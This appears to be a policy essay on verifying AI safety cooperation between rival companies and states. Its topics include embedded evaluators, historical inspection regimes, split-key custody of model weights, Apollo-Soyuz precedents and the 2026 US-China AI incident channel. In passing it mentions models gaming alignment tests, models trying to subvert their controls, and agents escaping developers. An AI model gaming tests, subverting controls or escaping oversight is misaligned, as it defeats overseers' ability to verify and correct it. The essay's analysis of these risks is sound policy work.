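METR's access revealed information that Anthropic's public statements had not. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rivals who relied on Anthropic's public report would not have known this until November.

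Even with this much access, METR could not measure the pace of progress precisely. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. If Anthropic and its rivals had agreed to hold progress to 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. A limit on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, would be more practical.

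Nobody has estimated how much misconduct embedded evaluators would miss. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is enough to verify yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned to game the test during training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims, which evaluators then try to disprove. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Evaluators could disprove this by finding one such attempt, but they could not fully prove it, however many clean records they checked.

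Rivals would probably trust an evaluator more if it visited all of them. METR did something like this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This arrangement lets one organisation compare four rivals' models without any of them seeing another's, but it also makes that organisation a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

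It is also hard to pay for all this without compromising the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space, but charities may not be able to fund such work at every developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has the money, but it earns its income by helping clients use AI. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators.

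### What international inspectors caught and missed

Older inspection bodies have been better at checking known sites than at finding secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and reports violations to the United Nations Security Council. Around 2000, Iran was secretly expanding its nuclear programme. An Iranian opposition group exposed the work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The inspectors did better once they knew where to look, and after the 2015 nuclear deal they verified that Iran was complying. Iran continued to comply for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018.

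Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, employed more than 50,000 people and ran for 16 years before the first senior defector revealed it in 1989. When the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty in 2001, its ambassador argued that a country that cheated could still "conceal significant efforts" at sites it did not have to declare.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger formal power. Any member can request an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country can't refuse. No member had used this power by 2025, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Catching a violator may also achieve little. Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and kept using the weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021,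 but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council protected it from anything worse.

People, rather than routine inspections, exposed the secret programmes of Iran and the Soviet Union. OpenAI's restrictions on talking to employees therefore look like a serious weakness, because employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden model. An AI project may also need far fewer people than the Soviet Union's Biopreparat did, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

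### Protecting shared weights

Partners in a joint project would also have to stop one another from leaving with the model. Under Forethought's rule, six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the encrypted weights. The usual way to enforce a rule like this is to split the key.

For example, to let any two of three partners unlock the weights, the project could draw a straight line on a graph and use the height at which it crosses the vertical axis as the key. Each partner gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Any two partners can combine their points to work out the line, and therefore the key. To require six partners out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

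Split custody makes theft harder but obstruction easier. Under the six-of-nine rule, six founders could conspire to take the weights, and any four could lock everybody out. If the rule required eight founders, any two could lock everybody out.

Splitting the key is easier than protecting the weights while the model is in use. Running a large model with encrypted weights is far too slow to be practical, so the project would have to decrypt them whenever it trained or used the model. A split key therefore protects a stored copy, but a partner that controlled the building might copy the weights while the model was running. Some chips can keep decrypted weights in protected memory, though people with physical access have broken similar protections. Forethought recommends splitting the key only "if technically feasible".

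Limiting how fast data can leave the building is a cruder safeguard that already works. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would take three months to leak through a connection of one megabit per second. The same connection could carry text replies to about 600 people at once, which would be enough for a laboratory but not for a company with millions of customers. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

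The project could put its data centre in a neutral country, so that no member could send in its own police. But the host could still send in its police, and it might not have enough electricity. Singapore, which some proponents of a single project suggest as a host, stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, partly because they used so much power. Spreading data centres among the founders, as Forethought proposes, would give each founder something to withhold if another broke the rules. But every extra site needs its own guards, and training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place.

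Staff vetting is slow, and partners have to trust one another's checks. An American background check for top secret work can take more than six months. In the Manhattan Project, American officials accepted British assurances about Klaus Fuchs, who was already a Soviet spy. A joint project could make every member check every recruit, but that would take even longer and give each government a way to block people it disliked. Strict nationality rules would also exclude many good researchers, since a large share of those working in the United States were born abroad, many of them in China.

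## Can limited safety cooperation grow into joint development?

Limited safety cooperation between rival superpowers has grown into joint development once. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to make their spacecraft able to dock with each other, partly so that each could rescue the other's crews, and in 1998 Americans and Russians began assembling a space station together. But the Soviet Union collapsed in between, which explains the joint station more than the docking agreement does. Cooperation between rival AI companies has so far gone little further than testing models already on sale. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said what counts as an incident.

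### From a docking port to a space station

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and its crew barely got home. That October, American and Soviet engineers met to discuss how their countries' ships might dock with each other. Both countries' designs used a probe on one ship and a socket on the other, but at the time neither country's probe fitted the other's socket.

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space agreement in Moscow on 24 May 1972. They promised to develop compatible docking systems to make human spaceflight safer, and to test them in 1975. The engineers designed a port that could join any other port of the same kind, so neither country had to take the passive role. They agreed on the parts that touched, and each side designed most of the rest itself. The American port absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulics, and the Soviet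 port with an electromechanical system.

The ships also had different air. Apollo used pure oxygen at about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air at normal pressure, so anyone who moved too quickly from Soyuz to Apollo risked the bends. NASA built an airlock to go between the ships, and Soviet engineers lowered the pressure in Soyuz. Each side also had to talk about its failures. Soviet officials explained to NASA how three cosmonauts had died in 1971, when a valve opened too early and let the air out of their capsule.

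The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975, and the crews visited each other over two days. It was the last Apollo to fly, so the United States no longer had a ship with the common docking port, and nobody used the system for a rescue. In 1977 the two governments renewed their agreement and discussed docking the American space shuttle with a Soviet station, but they dropped the idea as relations got worse. The United States let the agreement lapse in 1982, after Poland's Soviet-backed government had imposed martial law. The next agreement that led to a joint crewed flight came in 1992.

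Less demanding safety arrangements survived. In September 1982, a few months after the space agreement lapsed, a Soviet satellite helped rescuers find the survivors of a plane crash in Canada. The satellite was part of COSPAS-SARSAT, which the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and France had set up to locate distress signals. At the 1972 summit, the superpowers had also agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding, and their navies kept meeting to review incidents through the 1980s. Neither arrangement led to joint development, but both superpowers kept benefiting from these arrangements when they could agree on little else.

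In June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the American and Russian presidents agreed on joint flights to Mir, the Russian space station. The following year, the United States invited Russia to join the station it was planning with Europe, Japan and Canada. The planned station was badly over budget, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had long experience of keeping people in orbit, and it needed money. American officials also wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home, so that they wouldn't help other countries build missiles. The shuttle Atlantis docked with Mir in June 1995. Russia built the first piece of the International Space Station with American money, and it went into orbit in November 1998.

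### Habit, hardware and the Soviet collapse

The flights to Mir drew on hardware and experience from the 1975 flight. Atlantis docked using a Russian port developed from the 1975 design, which Soviet engineers had kept working on for their own shuttle. Thomas Stafford, who had commanded the Apollo crew, reviewed the plans for the Mir flights. But this doesn't seem to have saved much time. It took about three years to get from the 1972 agreement to a docking, and about three years again after 1992, though the second job was harder because the vehicles were far heavier.

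The timing suggests that the Soviet collapse mattered most. A compatible docking port had existed since 1975, but neither government had found a good enough reason to use it. By 1992, Russia was no longer a declared enemy, had lost most of its budget, and had expertise that the United States wanted.

The shuttle flights to Mir are weak evidence that small steps lead to a large one, because the governments had decided to build the new station in 1993, before any shuttle had docked with Mir. NASA called the flights Phase One of the station programme, and the Americans and Russians who lived through a fire and a collision on Mir together in 1997 were practising for something their leaders had already chosen.

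The habit of cooperation may have mattered more once the United States and Russia depended on each other. From 2011 to 2020, only Russian ships could carry American astronauts to the International Space Station. Russian engines help keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply power to the Russian side. The partnership continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

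Even the International Space Station falls short of joint development, because each partner owns the modules it supplied and the modules connect at agreed ports. Members of the ITER fusion project similarly contribute finished parts. An AI model can't be divided this way, because training adjusts all its weights together. Rivals could connect separately trained models through a common interface, but each would still have its own model and its own reasons to race.

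China is not part of the International Space Station. Since 2011, Congress has repeatedly attached a provision to NASA's budget, known as the Wolf Amendment, that bars the agency from working directly with China or Chinese companies without special permission. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind it, was worried about stolen technology and human rights. China has since built its own space station.

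Yet NASA and China still share warnings about collisions. In 2021 they exchanged orbital data so that their Mars probes wouldn't collide. Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said in October 2025 that NASA had for years warned China when their satellites might collide and offered to move its own. China had just sent its first such warning to NASA and offered to move its own satellite. One-sided warnings can therefore become mutual even between countries that are barred from closer cooperation, but this took years and has not led to a joint spacecraft.

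### How much trust does a kept promise buy?

Keeping a small promise tests a partner only if breaking it would be tempting. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival keeps any promise 95% of the time. An untrustworthy one keeps an easy promise 80% of the time, because it would gain little by breaking it. If the rival keeps ten easy promises in a row, the chance that it is trustworthy rises from 50% to about 85%. If it instead keeps a single promise that an untrustworthy rival would keep only 20% of the time, the chance rises from 50% to about 83%.

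These numbers are invented, and the ten promises count for this much only if each is an independent test. But they suggest why routine exchanges build trust slowly. A company that warns its rivals about somebody else's jailbreak shows them very little about itself. They would learn more if it promptly reported an accident that made it look careless.

### What companies would have to show one another

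Each step from testing towards joint training would expose more of what AI companies compete on.

| Step | What a developer exposes | How far rivals have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Answers that customers can mostly get anyway, plus behaviour with some safeguards relaxed | OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Testing unreleased models | How good its next product is, roughly when it will appear and where it is weak | Two companies came close to a deal on further testing; outside evaluators have had access |
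| Sharing safety methods | Parts of its training process, and the failures that led to them | Some exchange of information, but no standing joint team |
| Training a model together | Data, code, unfinished weights and what its staff know | Nothing announced |

The second step is much harder than the first. A rival that tests an unreleased model could use the model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. A contract could forbid this, but the developer might struggle to prove that the rival had broken it. Using outside evaluators such as METR avoids the problem, but the companies then learn to trust the evaluator rather than one another.

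Sharing safety methods is risky because they can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This makes models less likely to give harmful replies, but also more useful and so easier to sell. A company that gave a rival a better version of this method would also be helping the rival improve its product.

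Limited safety cooperation does not seem to lead naturally to joint development. Even the founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could agree on common standards without ever giving one another access to an unreleased model.

### Which safety research could rival states share?

For states, the risks of cooperating on AI safety go beyond lost sales. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four of them. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets (such as weaknesses in a country's power grid), or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. The paper then examines how these risks apply to four areas of research.

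| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner plants a hidden flaw | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States bend the standards in their own favour | Better |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the chips or software to build stronger models | Worse |
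| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities together | Tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Worse |

Verification suits rivals because it usually confirms something a developer has already claimed, so the partners need not learn anything new about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of limited resolution. A partner might build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

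Evaluations reveal more sensitive information because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built this instruction into some products. A rival that learned such a technique during a joint test could use it immediately. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks may also require secret knowledge of how to carry them out.

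Some work within the four areas is much safer than the rest. Rivals could test models for bias or false statements without revealing military secrets, or share the software that runs evaluations without sharing the questions. They could also test the systems that monitor a model, which Bucknall and colleagues think would reveal less than testing the model itself.

They rank the kinds of cooperation by their judgement of the risk, and leave open how much each would improve safety. Protocols are safe to share largely because they record what everybody already knows, so agreeing on one is a poor test of whether rivals would share anything valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic in effect started with evaluations, at the riskier end of the ranking, but neither had to worry about arming a foreign military.

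Cooperation between scientists doesn't reliably spread to governments. American and Chinese researchers write papers together more often than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety have been in China. But the two governments didn't hold a dedicated dialogue on AI until May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement gave neither country access to the other's systems.

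### The US-China agreement of September 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

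A reported near miss had just shown one way such an incident might start. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report from 18 September about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst realized the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the talks.

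Trump was reluctant to go far, writing on the day he met Xi in Washington that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). But at the end of the visit the governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next round by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

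The White House didn't define an incident either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. So it is impossible to tell whether the United States would have to warn China about an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which had no reported Chinese target.

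The threshold for reporting matters because AI accidents have become common. Huxiu cites a British think tank that counted 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. Officials would soon stop reading the reports if countries sent one for every case, but a country that reported only what it considered a serious threat to national security could keep quiet about almost anything embarrassing.

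According to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to China's negotiators had hoped that China and the United States would agree in November on grades of risk, and on which incidents a country must report, how quickly and in how much detail. They also wanted consequences for failing to report. With those rules, reporting through the channel would become an obligation that each side could accuse the other of breaking.

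### What the November round produced

Bessent had also raised expectations on 10 November, when he said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would have involved evaluations, one of the areas where Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation between rivals harder.

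After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent's main news on AI was that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes and not to let AI start major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for closer communication about its risks, but does not mention a military agreement or the incident channel.

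Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Public accounts do not make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Neither government is known to have announced a definition of an incident, a contact point for the channel or an exchange of testing methods. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

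Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. The military promise is coordination, because each country would carry it out within its own forces. There is no published way to verify it, and doing so would be difficult because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed an AI's advice or simply approved it.

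### Chips, theft and shared accidents

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent saw no conflict with the military agreement. He told CNBC that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American developers to stay ahead.

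The negotiators have mostly left chip controls out of the talks. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the controls were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. Leaving them out probably made the talks possible, but it also limits what the talks can lead to, because any agreement on pacing would have to deal with compute. Lim and Kok report that China has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. A limit on training would look like such a measure while the United States was ahead and restricting China's access to chips.

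The accusations of theft are a more direct obstacle to joint research. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Agreeing on a definition of an incident would not give Chinese researchers access to model output, but a joint test of an unreleased American model would give them the kind of output that the United States accuses Chinese companies of stealing.

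However, the United States and China would suffer from some of the same accidents. An AI agent that escapes from an American company could attack Chinese computers as easily as American ones, and the victims might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government. Each country would therefore benefit from the other's warnings, even if it hopes to win the race. The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in preventing accidents in 1962, when Americans told the Soviets about locks for nuclear weapons, but sharing the locks didn't require anyone to admit to an accident, as warning about an escaped agent would.

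### Should cooperation stop at warnings?

Some officials and researchers think a warning system is about as far as the two countries should or can go. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme of control". He worries that talks about accidents could lead to rules for American developers.

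Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued to Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Officials could agree on contacts, levels of incident severity and emergency procedures, then use them to find out what had happened before either side overreacted. This resembles the agreement on incidents at sea, which lasted because it didn't depend on good relations between the navies.

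A channel can still fail when it is needed. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set up an alert system but wonders whether they would use it well. He also points out that private companies have no part in it. That is a serious gap, because the first people to learn of an escaped model will often work for its developer, and a government can't pass on a warning until they report it. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own testing. Harjani expects little change in the competition between the two countries.

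Others see the channel as a beginning. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thinks more substantial talks will come once trust has grown, and could eventually cover distillation and AI weapons. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants to move faster. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he calls the September agreement a good first step but notes that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and sees American policy as an obstacle. According to commentary republished by Wallstreetcn, California state senator Jerry McNerney said his state could try out cooperation first if the federal government was slow.

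Under Abiri's idea, each country could require its own developers to pass similar tests and keep the questions and results to itself, without a joint laboratory or joint testing. Neither would have to show the other an unreleased model, but each would have to trust that the other's tests were real. Joint research on verification could reduce that problem, and Bucknall and colleagues think it is one of the two areas where rivals can cooperate most safely. In 1988, Soviet and American scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, which is a precedent for starting such work before a broader agreement exists.

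The space programmes suggest a further reason to do this groundwork early, even if it doesn't create trust. When politics changed in 1992, engineers already had a docking port to work from, and some of the people involved knew one another. If an accident or a change of leadership made the United States and China want a deeper agreement on AI, they might have much less than three years to work out how to check it.
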